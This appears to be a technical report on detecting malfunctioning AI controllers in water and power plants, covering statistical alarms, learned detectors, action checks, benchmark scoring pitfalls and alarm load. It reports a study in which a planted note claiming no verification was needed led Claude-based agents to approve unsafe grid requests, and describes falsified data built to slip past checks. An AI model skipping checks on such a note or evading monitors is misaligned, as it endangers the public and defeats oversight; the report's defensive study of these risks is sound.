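In Xia's simulation, an automatic check used a computer model of the grid to decide whether solar units could increase their output without pushing the voltage too high. When the records listed the wrong position for a switch, the check alone approved 44 per cent of the unsafe requests. Adding a misfit test reduced this to zero, but the check then also rejected every safe request until someone corrected the records. When the records listed one solar unit on the wrong phase of the supply, adding the test only reduced approvals of unsafe requests from 43 to 42 per cent.

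### Adding up small deviations

A common alarm rule is the three-sigma limit, which triggers when a reading is more than three standard deviations from normal. It uses only the latest reading, so it may overlook a small error that persists. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + r_t − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

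Here r_t is the latest residual divided by its normal standard deviation, and the sum starts at zero. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains the other two parts of the formula. A plain sum of random errors would drift further from zero over time, so the test subtracts an allowance k at each step, which pulls the sum down unless the deviation is real. Resetting negative sums to zero discards earlier evidence of normal operation, so the test can respond quickly when something changes. The best k is half the shift to be detected. This formula detects increases, and a second sum using −r_t detects decreases.

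In an example from the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, readings average 50 with a standard deviation of 5 until the average rises to about 56.5 at the eighth reading. No reading crosses the three-sigma limit of 65, but a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart with k = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of h = 5 detects the change. The CUSUM rises from 0.1 to 5.9, crossing the threshold on the fifth reading after the change.

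The same chapter compares the two rules by the average number of readings before an alarm, watching for both increases and decreases:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma limit | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the three-sigma limit, with fewer false alarms. The three-sigma limit is faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more. Plants often run both, since they take almost no computation.

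Raising h reduces false alarms but delays real ones. SAS, the statistics software company, publishes tables of this trade-off. The times below assume a reading every three minutes, as the water works' analyser produces.

| h | Between false alarms | To detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 168 readings (8 hours) | 8.4 readings (25 minutes) |
| 5 | 465 readings (23 hours) | 10.4 readings (31 minutes) |
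| 6 | 1,277 readings (64 hours) | 12.4 readings (37 minutes) |

Raising h by one unit delays detection by two readings, because the sum grows by only half a unit per reading (one for the shift minus 0.5 for the allowance). It also makes false alarms nearly three times rarer, which is usually worth the delay if the malfunction takes a day to do harm. In the earlier overdose example, however, the valve and the operator needed 15 of the 30 minutes available, so even h = 4 would be too slow. A simple limit would detect a large overdose within a reading or two, and the CUSUM is meant to detect smaller errors.

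These tables assume that each reading's error is independent of the one before, which is rarely true in a plant. Bourazas describes a one-sided CUSUM designed to give a false alarm every 200 readings. When half of each deviation carries over to the next reading, it gives one every 38 readings. The remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors. iTeh's *Control charts*, an international standard on CUSUM charts, lists this dependence among the special situations it covers.

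### Learned models of normal operation

When a plant has no accurate physical model, engineers can instead use past records to learn how its measurements normally move together. Principal component analysis (PCA), which plants have used for decades, summarizes the readings from many correlated sensors in a few combined quantities. A new set of readings is suspicious if those quantities take unusual values or no longer reproduce the individual readings well.

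An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses readings and reconstructs them, and it can learn curved relationships between readings as well as linear ones. It might compress 40 readings into 5 numbers and reconstruct all 40 from those. After training on normal operation, it should reconstruct normal readings accurately and make larger errors when a relationship breaks, for example when a pump draws more current but delivers less water. A forecasting network predicts the next readings from recent ones, and its errors are residuals that can go into a CUSUM.

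Methods that learn normal operation from a plant's records need no examples of malfunctions, which is a big advantage because plants have few. But they treat whatever is in the records as normal, even a valve that leaked throughout the training period. They may also raise alarms for weeks after a harmless change in how the plant is run, because the records don't include it.

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. He altered recordings of normal operation to imitate cyberattacks. In one case, a sensor drifted slowly and sometimes dropped out. In another, small, infrequent set-point changes each looked like one an operator might make. An AI that malfunctions within its permitted range could leave similar traces, though Blakely did not test that.

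One study generated every disturbance at four levels of severity. At the lowest level, the altered values stayed within the plant's normal operating range. At the next, they left that range but stayed within each sensor's permitted limits, so a limit alarm would not go off. A more complex detector needs to be useful at this second level, where classical methods such as PCA did better than neural ones, although detection fell for both on the real plant. Engineers therefore have good reason to try PCA before an autoencoder.

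### Inputs unlike the training data

A learned controller is least reliable in conditions that its training data did not cover, and a monitor can check for such conditions before the AI acts. The simplest test measures the distance from the current input to the nearest training example and triggers an alarm if that distance exceeds a threshold. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) applies this test to a robot's camera images. The test can detect unusual combinations of values that are each ordinary. For example, hot evenings and low water demand are both ordinary, but together they may mean that a main has burst upstream of the meter.

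Reinforcement-learning controllers act continuously, so it makes sense to test a stretch of operation instead of a single moment. For each stretch, *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only the average of the readings and a score for how closely they resemble a summary of the training data. On standard test suites, this detector was about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong alternatives and needed roughly one six-hundredth of the computing. That would let it run on the small computers found in substations and pumping stations, although the tests did not involve plant data.

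More elaborate signals don't always help. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether a detector improves if it compares the likelihood of each change in the system with the likelihood of the reverse change. The comparison brought no advantage, and a version that used only the forward likelihood did better on one measure of accuracy and triggered sooner. The forward likelihood is similar to an engineer's residual, because it measures how well the system's next state fits its last state and the last command.

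Tests of this kind detect sudden drift well, such as a storm more severe than any on record, but they can miss gradual drift completely. As data centres spread, for example, a demand forecaster still receives ordinary temperatures and times of day, and only its forecast errors reveal the change.

### Confidence and disagreement

Many models produce a confidence score along with their output. This score is readily available for use as an alarm, but it can be wrong in the same situations as the output.

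Disagreement between several models is more informative. A utility could train five demand forecasters on different parts of its records. On an ordinary day they might all predict between 980 and 1,010 megawatts. In a storm unlike any in those records, the predictions might range from 700 to 1,150 megawatts, so the operator would have reason to distrust them before the actual demand is known.

However, models with the same design and similar training tend to be wrong together. Xia cites experiments with ordinary software in which separately developed versions of a program failed together more often than independence would predict. It is therefore better to compare a neural network with a physical formula or the old control program than with four more neural networks. Neither comparison helps if the systems share a faulty sensor or a wrong target.

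### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Most of these methods produce a score, and someone has to decide how high is too high. Conformal prediction does this without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. The engineer collects n scores from normal operation and calculates, for each new score,

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

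The alarm triggers when p is at or below a chosen rate α. With 999 reference scores and α = 0.1 per cent, it triggers only if the new score is higher than all of them. If the new reading is also normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000. With a reading every three minutes, this means about one false alarm every two days. With fewer than 999 reference scores, the alarm could never trigger at this α.

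The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that produced random numbers would satisfy it and still miss 99.9 per cent of malfunctions. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that the guarantee is a property of the calibration procedure, not of the detector.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means the order of the scores carries no information. Plant data usually breaks this assumption. Readings taken minutes apart resemble each other, and a threshold calibrated in summer may be wrong in January. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a robotics paper, uses this calibration method and warns that wear, sensor drift and changes in how people operate the machine weaken the guarantee.

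One way to avoid the first problem is to treat a whole run as one example. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) requires only that complete runs be exchangeable, so readings within a run may depend on each other. The robotics paper similarly takes the highest smoothed score from each run. A waterworks could use the highest score from each day and set off the alarm as soon as the current day's score exceeds the threshold. To keep false alarms to 1 per cent of days, it would need data from at least 99 normal days. Summer days would still not be exchangeable with winter ones.

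Other methods adjust the threshold as conditions change. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) describes recent methods that control the error rate over the long run but don't guarantee it at each moment. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) also presents a method meant to maintain a chosen alarm rate when the data shifts. Adjusting the threshold is useful for seasonal changes but risky for slow malfunctions. If a controller gets gradually worse, the anomaly scores rise, and a threshold that keeps the alarm rate constant may rise with them.

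### Checking the AI's actions

The most direct way to monitor an AI is to examine its commands. A basic monitor checks each command against a list of permitted ones and counts how many arrive per hour. A more informative monitor runs the old controller alongside the AI but disconnected from the equipment, and records how their commands differ. Some difference is expected because the AI is meant to improve on the old controller, but a sudden increase deserves attention. For an AI that recommends maintenance, CISA describes a related method that uses ordinary statistical process control to find outliers in the AI's predictions of equipment downtime.

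Researchers have begun to check the physical consequences of each action proposed by AI agents, which can act in many different ways. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built a program that simulates each proposed action on a model of the grid and releases it only if the grid stays connected, no line or generator exceeds its limit, and the amount of disconnected load stays within a set limit. The program sends rejected actions to an operator with a list of the violated conditions.

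Rafy tested TwinGridShield on a simulated grid with 14 nodes, using a source of proposals set up to be unsafe most of the time. The source produced 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials. A check of the commands' format released all 421, a filter for suspicious text released 210, and TwinGridShield released none. TwinGridShield typically took 0.18 milliseconds, though a real grid would take longer to simulate.

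Rafy acknowledges that the perfect score overstates the program's reliability, because the program checked actions with the same grid model that decided which ones counted as unsafe. When the lines could carry 20 per cent less than the model assumed, the program accepted 30 per cent of the unsafe actions. With errors of up to 20 per cent in the load measurements, it accepted 5.6 per cent. A random generator proposed the actions, so the experiment does not show how often a language model would propose unsafe ones.

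An agent may also reach a harmful result through steps that are each harmless. *ProbGuard* (2025) estimates, at each step, the probability that the rest of the run will remain safe, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. This adds a delay of less than 50 milliseconds for agents that control robots and about 100 milliseconds for automated driving. Such delays would be acceptable for dispatching power stations but far too long for a protection relay. The estimate depends on which situations ProbGuard has learned to treat as dangerous, so it could miss unfamiliar dangers.

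### When the AI and its check share the same data

The main experiment in Xia's paper tested what happens when both the AI and the check rely on false data. The simulated grid had 123 nodes, and the check evaluated 1,654 requests to increase solar output. Xia deliberately placed the requests close to the voltage limit of 5 per cent above normal.

When someone falsified the solar units' data in a way designed to avoid detection, the check approved 95 per cent of the unsafe requests, even though the misfit test for bad data was on throughout. Requesting the readings again did not help, because the new readings were also false.

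Xia then added voltage readings from four smart meters that the attacker could not influence. A check that compared these readings with the calculated state of the grid still let 58 per cent of unsafe requests through, because the false data caused errors at only a few points, and those errors were small enough to be mistaken for meter error. A better check added the voltage increase that the request would cause to the metered voltage, rather than the calculated voltage, and compared the sum with the limit. Combined with a small trial of each request, it let 3.1 per cent through.

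However, the method also rejected 22 per cent of safe requests, all of them within 1 per cent of the limit. When the attacker adapted the false data to this method, 20 per cent of unsafe requests got through. That is much worse than 3.1 per cent, but better than the 78 per cent that got through when Xia instead fed the same four readings into the calculation of the grid's state.

Xia also replaced the automatic requests with agents based on three Claude models, which could read the meters themselves and did so in 89 to 100 per cent of runs. With false data, the agents' decisions caused no violations in 174 unsafe cases, so they were more careful than Xia had predicted. But a note claiming that no verification was necessary was enough to make the smallest model approve two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and a larger one approve a third after reading meters in the wrong places. Xia's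 check blocked all three requests.

The agents also allowed only 68 to 76 per cent of the solar output that was safe to release, compared with 96 per cent when the check was paired with a simple program that treated its data as correct. When the check was optional, the agents used it in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Almost all of the remaining errors came from the check itself. Xia's paper is a single-author preprint based on simulation, but it gives unusually direct evidence that an independent measurement can be more useful than a stricter test of the same data.

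### Slow drift

Suppose the chlorine analyser drifts and reads 0.02 milligrams per litre lower every week. Its readings stay within all their limits for months, and no two successive readings differ suspiciously. Many monitors also recalculate the normal value from recent data. If a monitor uses the average of the past seven days, that average drifts down too, so the reading never falls more than about 0.01 milligrams per litre below it.

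Comparing the analyser with something that does not drift solves this problem. Staff could test a water sample by hand each week and run a CUSUM on the difference between the hand test and the analyser's reading. If these differences normally have a standard deviation of 0.05, the analyser's error grows by 0.4 standard deviations, or 0.02, a week. Ignoring random noise, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 would take the values 0, 0.3, 1.0, 2.1, 3.6 and 5.5. It would cross an alarm threshold of h = 5 in the sixth week, when the analyser is off by 0.12.

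The same approach works for detecting drift in the AI itself. A utility can forecast demand with a simple fixed rule, such as using demand at the same hour a week earlier, and track how much more accurate the AI's forecasts are. If that advantage shrinks month after month, the model probably no longer fits the grid. Comparing the AI only with its own recent performance would hide this gradual decline.

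### Feedback from the AI's own actions

Closed-loop AI changes the data people use to judge it, a problem that advisory AI mostly avoids. The closer a controller holds a sensor's reading to its target, the more completely it hides a fault in that sensor. Suppose the fouled analyser now reads 20 per cent too low and the target is 1 milligram per litre. Without a controller, the reading would fall to 0.8 and trigger an alarm. A controller would increase the dose until the reading returned to 1.0, so the screen would show the plant on target while the true concentration was 1.25.

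The evidence of a malfunction then appears in the dosing command. If the water normally uses up 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, the dose has risen from 2 to 2.25 milligrams per litre with no change in the river. A monitor therefore has to compare the dose with the one the river conditions require, as well as watch the chlorine reading. Tests on altered recordings, such as Blakely's, can't show whether a detector would catch this kind of malfunction, because no controller reacts to the alterations.

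Acting on a correct prediction can also remove the evidence that it was correct. Entergy Louisiana's system predicts which transformers are about to fail, and a crew may then replace them. The records alone don't show whether a replaced transformer was about to fail, but inspecting it would.

A monitor that learned from years of human operation will raise alarms when an AI starts to run the plant differently. If engineers then retrain it on data from the AI's operation, the monitor will treat the AI's usual behavior as normal, even where that behavior is faulty. It is safer to keep the older data and add data from regular periods when the backup controller runs the plant. Running the backup regularly also confirms that it still works.

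A good controller also keeps the plant so steady that engineers can learn little from its data about how the plant would respond to a larger change. They can find out by deliberately making a small change. In Xia's simulation, the trial applied a quarter or half of the requested increase and compared the effect on the meters with the prediction. When the records put a solar unit on the wrong phase, this trial alone cut the share of unsafe requests that were approved from 42 to 21 per cent. Combined with the check on the metered voltage, it cut the share to 12 per cent. Most of the missed cases involved the smaller trial, whose effect was hard to distinguish from meter noise. A larger trial would have had a clearer effect, but it would have taken the grid closer to the limit.

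## How well do detectors perform, and what do false alarms cost?

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need recordings from a plant where they know exactly when something went wrong. Utilities seldom publish such recordings. *The Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) calls the absence of detailed records from attacked water utilities a major limitation of the field. Most published results therefore come from a few small plants and simulations that researchers set up and attacked themselves.

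### The test beds

SWaT, at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), is a scaled-down water treatment plant with six stages and an output of about 19 litres a minute. Goh, Adepu and colleagues, who published the original data, ran it continuously for 11 days. The research team launched 41 attacks during the last four days, according to SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* describes a sister plant, usually written WADI, that imitates a city's distribution network. WADI's operators later deleted readings from its "normal" data that were recorded while the plant was unstable.

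The South Korean HAI testbed connects a boiler, a turbine and a small water plant through a simulator of power generation, so a disturbance in one affects the others. The attacks in the 2022 version of the dataset are deliberately subtle. *HAI Dataset* estimates from baseline scores that they are about four times harder to detect than those in the previous year's version.

BATADAL was a 2017 contest that used simulated data from C-Town, a model of a real medium-sized water network with 7 tanks and 11 pumps.

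| Test bed | Measured quantities | Normal operation | Data with attacks | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (2015) | 51 | 7 days | 4 days | 41 |
| WADI | 123 | 14 days | 2 days | 15 |
| HAI (2022 version) | 86 | 279 hours | 100 hours | 58 |
| BATADAL | 43 | 365 days | 899 hours under attack | 14 |

Ordinary industrial controllers ran all of these plants, and the staged faults were attacks. In one BATADAL attack, the pump controller worked as designed throughout, but a false reading of 0.5 metres for a storage tank caused it to keep two pumps running for 60 hours. The tank filled to its 6.5-metre limit and spilled, while a second deception hid the rising level from SCADA.

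Data from staged incidents is fair evidence of how well detectors would catch an AI that acts on bad input. It may also be some guide to how well they would catch one that acts outside its authority, since an unauthorised command has the same effect on a pump whoever sends it. It is very weak evidence about an AI that drifts or pursues the wrong target, because the incidents included neither. A learned controller might also mask faults that would be visible under an ordinary control loop.

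BATADAL's organisers gave half of each team's score for speed and half for accuracy. Speed was one minus the average fraction of an attack that had passed before the alarm. Accuracy was the average of the share of attack hours flagged and the share of normal hours left unflagged. An alarm that was always on would have scored 0.75, because it would have detected every attack immediately but also flagged every normal hour. The organisers accepted this because they considered a missed attack worse than a false alarm.

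The winning team scored 0.970, and three others scored between 0.896 and 0.949. Two more, at 0.802 and 0.773, barely beat an alarm that is always on, and the last team scored 0.534. The winners estimated the town's water demand, simulated the network and compared the result with the SCADA readings. However, they had the computer model that generated the data, and demand was unusually regular. Taormina and colleagues warn that a real utility might have neither advantage. The next three teams scored well without simulating the network, which is probably more informative than the winning score.

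### A scoring rule that favoured random numbers

Outside that contest, most researchers score detectors with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged readings that belong to a real incident. Recall is the share of incident readings that the detector flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For years, researchers applied a rule called point adjustment before scoring detectors. If a detector flags any reading during an incident, the rule counts every reading in that incident as flagged. This is reasonable in that an operator needs only one alert to start looking, but it means one lucky flag in a long incident can count as thousands of correct ones, while each false alarm still counts once.

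Suppose every attack lasts 1,000 readings and a detector flags 0.5 per cent of all readings at random. Its chance of hitting a given attack at least once is

1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99.3%

If attacks fill about 12 per cent of the recording, as they do in SWaT, the detector's precision after adjustment is 96 per cent and its F1 is 0.98. Despite these high scores, it would flag more than 400 normal readings a day at one reading a second.

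Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that this happens on the real data sets. They compared random scores with seven published methods. The table lists three of those methods and an untrained neural network.

| Detector | SWaT, adjusted F1 | SWaT, plain F1 | WADI, adjusted F1 | WADI, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.969 | 0.216 | 0.965 | 0.109 |
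| GDN | 0.935 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.57 |
| THOC | 0.880 | 0.612 | 0.506 | 0.130 |
| USAD | 0.846 | 0.791 | 0.429 | 0.232 |
| Untrained network | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.695 | 0.331 |

With the adjustment, random scores beat all seven methods on both plants. Without it, random scores do no better than an alarm that is always on, which would get 0.22 on SWaT and 0.11 on WADI. The adjustment also changes the order of the real methods. THOC ranks above USAD on both plants with the adjustment and below USAD without it.

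The untrained network is perhaps the more embarrassing result, because on WADI it beat every published method except GDN. Its output stays close to zero, so its "error" is roughly the size of the readings, which rises when a sensor value jumps. Kim and colleagues suggest that a new detector should at least have to outperform such a baseline. Even the plain scores overstate how well a detector would perform in a plant, because researchers usually pick the threshold that works best on the test data, while a plant has to choose its threshold before the fault occurs.

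### What replaced point adjustment

Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter scoring rule, PA%K, which credits a detector with a whole incident only if it flags more than K per cent of it. On the SWaT dataset, a trained network averaged 0.88 across all values of K, while randomly generated anomaly scores averaged 0.41.

Another remedy is to count incidents instead of readings. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) gives an example in which a detector finds one long incident and raises two false alarms. Its precision is 0.8 with point adjustment, but only one in three when counted by incident, which is closer to what an operator experiences.

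Neither measure accounts for how quickly a detector raises the alarm. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes a variant that counts an incident as found only if the alarm comes within the incident's first k readings. This looks like the best choice for planning a fallback, because k can be set from the time available for detection. The chlorine example left 15 minutes for detection, so an alarm after the fifth reading should not count.

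Other newer measures give partial credit for alarms close to an incident, or average over many thresholds. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random scores could still outscore real detectors under these measures, using 250 recordings from a public archive, each with one anomaly. In a single run, random scores rarely came close to the best real detector under any of the measures. They came close more often when Lyu kept only the best of several random runs, as a researcher might by trying several seeds and reporting the luckiest. Under affiliation F1, which rewards closeness in time, the best of three random runs came within 10 per cent of the best real detector on a quarter of the recordings, and the best of 41 did so on 98 per cent.

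Measures based on the ROC curve, which plots detections against false alarms, reached the one-quarter mark after nine to 11 runs. Measures based on precision and recall never reached it on that archive, because random flags cannot be right more often than anomalies occur. Lyu's paper is a single-author preprint and did not use SWaT, WADI or HAI, but its explanation for the difference should apply to those datasets too.

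*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) suggests correcting for luck directly:

adjusted score = (score − expected random score) / (maximum score − expected random score)

On a measure where random scores average 0.6, a detector that gets 0.8 is only halfway between chance and perfection.

Researchers have not settled on one measure. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports point-adjusted F1, alongside unadjusted F1 and PA%K, while *PhaseNet++* (2026), which tests a detector on SWaT, does not use point adjustment. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* concludes that it remains unclear which methods perform best, largely because of flawed evaluation. A buyer who sees an advertised F1 above 0.9 should ask how the vendor calculated it.

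### Recent results without the adjustment

*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang et al., 2026) examines five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI without point adjustment. It uses AUC to measure how well each detector's residuals separate attacks from normal operation. AUC is the probability that a random attack reading scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

On HAI, all five detectors scored between 0.84 and 0.91. On SWaT, four scored between 0.81 and 0.89, but the fifth, TranAD, scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. On WADI, scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.89. GeCo, which derives a model of the process from normal operation, was the best on SWaT but only fourth on HAI, so a plant cannot safely choose a detector by its rank elsewhere.

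Even a detector that ranks readings correctly needs a threshold for raising the alarm. Shi and colleagues set it so that 1 per cent of the normal training data would exceed it. On SWaT's later recording, four of the detectors were each in alarm for 78 to 80 per cent of normal operation, while GeCo was in alarm for 1.3 per cent. The plant's normal behaviour had apparently moved away from the training data within days. The researchers used their own score instead of each detector's original alarm rule, so the detectors as published might have done better or worse.

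Recalculating the threshold from recent data greatly improved one detector, NSIBF, which then flagged 71 per cent of attack readings and 3.3 per cent of normal ones. With the same change, GDN still had a false alarm rate of 10.4 per cent and found only 16 per cent of attack readings. Updating GDN's whole model of normal operation reduced its false alarm rate to 1.3 per cent, and it found 35 per cent of attack readings. Continual updating can also cause a detector to learn an attack as normal, as partly happened with a ten-hour attack in SWaT. Pausing the updates while alarms were frequent prevented most of the resulting loss in detection for GDN but not for TranAD.

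Updating everywhere raised the average AUC across all 15 combinations of detector and plant only from 0.751 to 0.759. Updating only where normal residuals had clearly grown raised it to 0.809, but that rule required each complete recording, which isn't available while a plant is running.

Clean training data also makes detectors look better than they are. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) added attack data to the "normal" records used to train 11 detectors on SWaT. A detector's performance on clean data did not predict how well it handled this contamination. Methods that compare a reading with its nearest neighbours degraded most, while PCA stayed relatively stable. A real plant's archive probably contains some unnoticed faults, which is another reason to try PCA early.

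### The base rate

Even a far better detector would raise many false alarms if it checked the plant often. A detector that checks once a second and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of normal readings, a lower rate than any in Shi and colleagues' tests above, would raise about 86 false alarms in a day of normal operation.

86,400 checks a day × 0.001 ≈ 86 false alarms a day, or about 2,600 in 30 days

If the plant has one real fault in that month and the detector detects it, about one alarm in 2,600 is genuine. Limiting false alarms to one a month would require an error rate of one in 2.6 million checks.

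A smaller share of a detector's flags are false on test-bed data than in a plant where faults are rare, because attacks make up so much of the test recordings. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) reports that anomalies make up 12.1 per cent of the test data for SWaT, 5.8 per cent for WADI and 4.0 per cent for HAI. If the detector above flags 70 per cent of the readings during an attack or fault, 99 per cent of its flags on SWaT would be correct. In a plant with a single one-hour fault a month, 49 per cent would be correct, and each month's correct flags would all come from that one hour.

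The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to check less often. At the same error rate, one check every three minutes gives 14 false alarms a month. That interval is reasonable for a chlorine tank but far too long for a microgrid that can leave its voltage limits in under half a second.

### Waiting and cross-checking

A persistence rule raises the alarm only after several flags in a row. If errors were independent, requiring two flags in a row would reduce 2,600 false alarms a month to 2.6, and requiring three would nearly eliminate them. But real errors tend to last, because a pump start or an air bubble disturbs many readings in succession. The right-hand column below assumes that each false flag has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another a second later, so a false episode lasts ten seconds on average. The overall share of flagged readings is still 0.1 per cent.

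| Flags in a row | Added delay | False alarms a month, independent errors | False alarms a month, lasting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2,592 | 259 |
| 2 | 1 second | 2.6 | 233 |
| 3 | 2 seconds | 0.003 | 210 |
| 10 | 9 seconds | almost none | 100 |
| 30 | 29 seconds | almost none | 12 |
| 60 | 59 seconds | almost none | 0.5 |

Lasting errors produce fewer separate false alarms to begin with than independent errors do, but waiting for more flags before raising an alarm removes them much more slowly. An engineer who assumed the errors were independent would require three flags, expecting no false alarms, and get 210 a month.

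The delays in the table also apply only if a real fault triggers a flag every second. If it triggers one only 70 per cent of the time, independently from second to second, the average wait for 30 flags in a row is about 41 hours. Requiring, say, 15 flags within the last 30 seconds is much safer. This rule would typically detect the same fault in about 21 seconds, but it would raise roughly 59 false alarms a month instead of 12. A cumulative sum is a similar compromise, since one normal reading reduces the evidence of a fault without erasing it.

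Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce false alarms without a fixed wait. Two independent detectors, each with a 0.1 per cent error rate, would both raise a false alarm at the same time about 2.6 times a month. But if 10 per cent of each detector's false alarms share a cause, such as a common sensor, those alone would produce about 259 coincidences a month. As with backup controllers, making the two more independent helps more than making either one more accurate. Requiring agreement also means missing more faults. If each detector independently finds 90 per cent of faults, both find only 81 per cent.

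Most BATADAL teams built detectors in several stages, and some used one stage to confirm what another had flagged. Taormina and colleagues think this can reduce errors, but the contest did not measure its effect separately.

### What a control room can absorb

Industry guidance gives a rough idea of how many alarms people can handle. The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, use targets that grew out of the British guide EEMUA 191. The recommended load for one operator is about 150 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, and the most that is manageable is about 300 a day. These figures cover every alarm from the whole plant, so the detector with 86 false alarms a day would use up more than half of the recommended 150 by itself.

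Bursts of alarms matter more than the average alarm rate. The same guidance defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. The standard example is the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, which used conventional automation. Investigators from Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and nobody could spot this among the alarms.

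An anomaly detector can easily add to a flood of alarms. When a large pump fails, dozens of relationships between readings break at once, and a detector that monitors each of them will raise dozens of correct alarms about a single fault. It helps to group these alarms into one message that identifies the most likely source. But detectors often can't identify the source, and few of the BATADAL teams tried to identify the attacked device.

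Missing alarms can be worse than false ones. On 14 August 2003, a programming error stalled the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, at 2:14 p.m. The software did not use AI. The joint American and Canadian task force that investigated that day's blackout found that the server running the program failed at 2:41. The stalled program moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians knew the servers had failed, but for more than an hour the operators did not realise that their alarms had stopped. Three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and failed between 3:05 and 3:41. By 4:15, around 50 million people had lost power.

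The operators relied on alarms to notice changes, so the grid seemed healthy when no alarms appeared. Neighbouring grid operators phoned to report signs of trouble, but the calls were easy to discount without alarms to support them. A detector therefore needs its own monitor, such as a separate device that checks for a test alarm every few minutes. The monitor is more important if alarms are tuned to be very rare, because staff then cannot tell from experience whether the detector works.

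### When the alarm switches the plant

An alarm can also switch control to the backup automatically. False alarms don't fatigue a program, so it reacts to the 2,600th as fast as to the first. But no operator checks a second screen and dismisses the false alarms before the switch, so each one changes how the plant runs.

Let p be the probability that the malfunction is real, given the alarm. H is the harm that switching would prevent, and C is the cost of a needless switch. Staying with the AI costs pH on average and switching costs (1 − p)C, so switching is worthwhile when

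p > C / (C + H)

If a needless switch does 1 per cent as much harm as the switch is meant to prevent, switching is worthwhile only when the chance that an alarm is real exceeds about 1 per cent. With one real fault and 2,592 false alarms a month, that chance is 0.04 per cent, so the plant would be better off ignoring the detector. If the rule requires 30 flags in a row and the detector's errors are lasting, there are 12 false alarms for each real fault. The chance is then nearly 8 per cent and switching is clearly right, provided that the fault triggers the rule and the plant can wait the extra 29 seconds. An alarm that is wrong 12 times out of 13 can therefore be a good trigger for an automatic switch, although many operators would stop trusting it.

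The cost C varies widely between plants. A data centre that returns smoothly to its old cooling rules may use only a little more electricity. On a grid, a needless disconnection removes supply and can push other equipment towards its limits, as in the Spanish blackout of 2025. C also includes the chance that the backup fails. If false alarms trigger a backup 12 times a month and it fails 1 per cent of the time, it will fail more than once a year on average. These failures are at least discovered while the AI still works, so it can take back control of the plant if the engineers have planned for that.

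For this reason, the two kinds of evidence in a monitored plant deserve different responses. Simplex switches when the plant is about to leave the recoverable set, when H is large and the switch cannot wait. An anomaly score usually rises while the plant is still well inside that set. It could trigger something less disruptive than a full switch, such as a message to the operator, a second measurement, or a temporary limit on how far the AI may move a set point. At the water works, a suspicious chlorine residual might restrict the AI to doses within 10 per cent of yesterday's until somebody has tested a sample by hand. If the alarm is false, the plant loses a little efficiency for an hour. If the river has changed, yesterday's dose may be wrong, so the restriction also needs a time limit.

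## Can human operators take over in time?

Many fallbacks depend on a person. For example, a detector alerts the operator, a distillation column returns to manual control, or a program passes a rejected action to a dispatcher. These fallbacks work only if the person can find out what is wrong and control the plant by hand before the harm is done.

Long before AI reached any control room, psychologists doubted that operators could take over in time. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant can make its operators more important but less able to do their job. She was writing about conventional automation in process plants and aircraft, but her argument applies to AI at least as well.

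### The hardest cases and the least practice

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators, who must also monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, whereas a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Someone who ran a plant by hand for ten years and has only watched it for the past five may be a beginner again. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than running the plant normally.

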